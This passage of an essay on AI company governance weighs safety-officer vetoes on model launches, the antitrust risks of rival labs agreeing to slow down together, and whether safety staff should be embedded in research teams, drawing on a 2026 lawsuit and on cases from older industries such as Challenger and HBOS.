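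A six-week delay is also a fairly easy case. If the researchers could not fix the fault for a year while competitors launched, employees might see their shares lose value and threaten to leave, and the board might grant the exception. The protections would ensure that the directors made that decision knowingly and that the government heard about it, but not that the directors refused.

### Would a veto help a less careful rival?

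Anthropic justified dropping its commitment to pause by arguing that if a careful company stops, less careful ones may take its customers and influence. Whether a pause makes the world more dangerous depends on how many customers switch. In a simple example, two companies each have half the market, and the chance of a disaster rises in proportion to each model's use. The chance would be 1% if everyone used the careful company's model and 3% if everyone used the rival's, so it is currently 2%. If the careful company withdraws its model and all its customers switch, the risk rises to 3%. But if fewer than a third switch and the rest wait, it falls below 2%. A short pause is therefore likely to do more good than harm. A long one is harder to defend, especially if the careful company would also lose influence over industry standards.

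Shared standards are the best reply to this objection, because a rival that must pass the same test gains much less from another company's refusal. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked the Senate for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. US standards would not bind a developer in China. The United States could require foreign models to meet them before sale, as the EU does with imported medicines, but this would not prevent dangerous training abroad.

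AI companies could also agree to slow down together, but that may be illegal. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate to slow AI progress. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind's co-founder publicly agreed the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued six days later. They argue that customers get less for their money when rivals agree to progress more slowly than competition would require. As further evidence of coordination, they cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

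The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). So their argument would not threaten a safety officer's veto within one company or a standard set by law, but it would threaten an agreement between safety officers at two rival companies that both would wait. Publicly supporting the same idea is weaker evidence of a deal than a signed agreement.

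Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to enable such talks. Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

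The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of what they want to do. Antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Sharing a test for dangerous abilities is probably much safer legally than agreeing on a launch date. If every company adopted the same test and published its results, each safety officer could refuse to approve a launch without coordinating with rivals, knowing that they faced the same test.

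### Should safety staff work inside the research teams?

When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024, it said it was integrating the team's work into its other research, and in 2026 it put its safety teams under a research executive. There is a good argument for integrating safety and research. Safety staff who help train a model can notice a problem in the first week and fix it, whereas a separate committee might hear of it a month before launch, when it can only delay or give in. Researchers may also speak more freely to a colleague than to someone with the power to stop their project. And because some of the danger now arises during training, people who see only the finished model will miss it.

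Experience in older industries supports the part of this argument about finding problems. Roger Boisjoly could warn about Challenger's O-rings because he had inspected the used parts himself, which a distant reviewer probably would not have done.

But experience in older industries counts against letting the research side decide what to do about a problem. Thiokol's managers reversed their engineers' advice, and the risk staff inside HBOS's divisions grew too close to the divisions' targets. The best comparison is the mortgage lender Berg studied, where requiring approval from outside the sales team cut defaults by more than half, probably because the risk managers had different incentives rather than greater skill. Loans are much easier to judge than AI models, though, so at an AI company, a reviewer from outside the research teams would rely more on what those teams chose to share.

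An AI company could put most of its safety staff inside the research teams and give veto power to a smaller group outside them. The smaller group would need its own access to the test results, and safety staff in the research teams would need the right to contact it without asking their managers. Staffing the smaller group would use up some scarce specialists. People who moved into it from research should wait before judging systems they had helped to build, as Gomez and colleagues recommend for auditors.

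OpenAI already has parts of this structure, with safety teams inside its research organisation and a Safety and Security Committee outside it. Mia Glaese runs both research and safety there. If a safety researcher thinks a training run should stop and she disagrees, the outcome may depend on whether the researcher can take the evidence to the committee without fear of losing their job.
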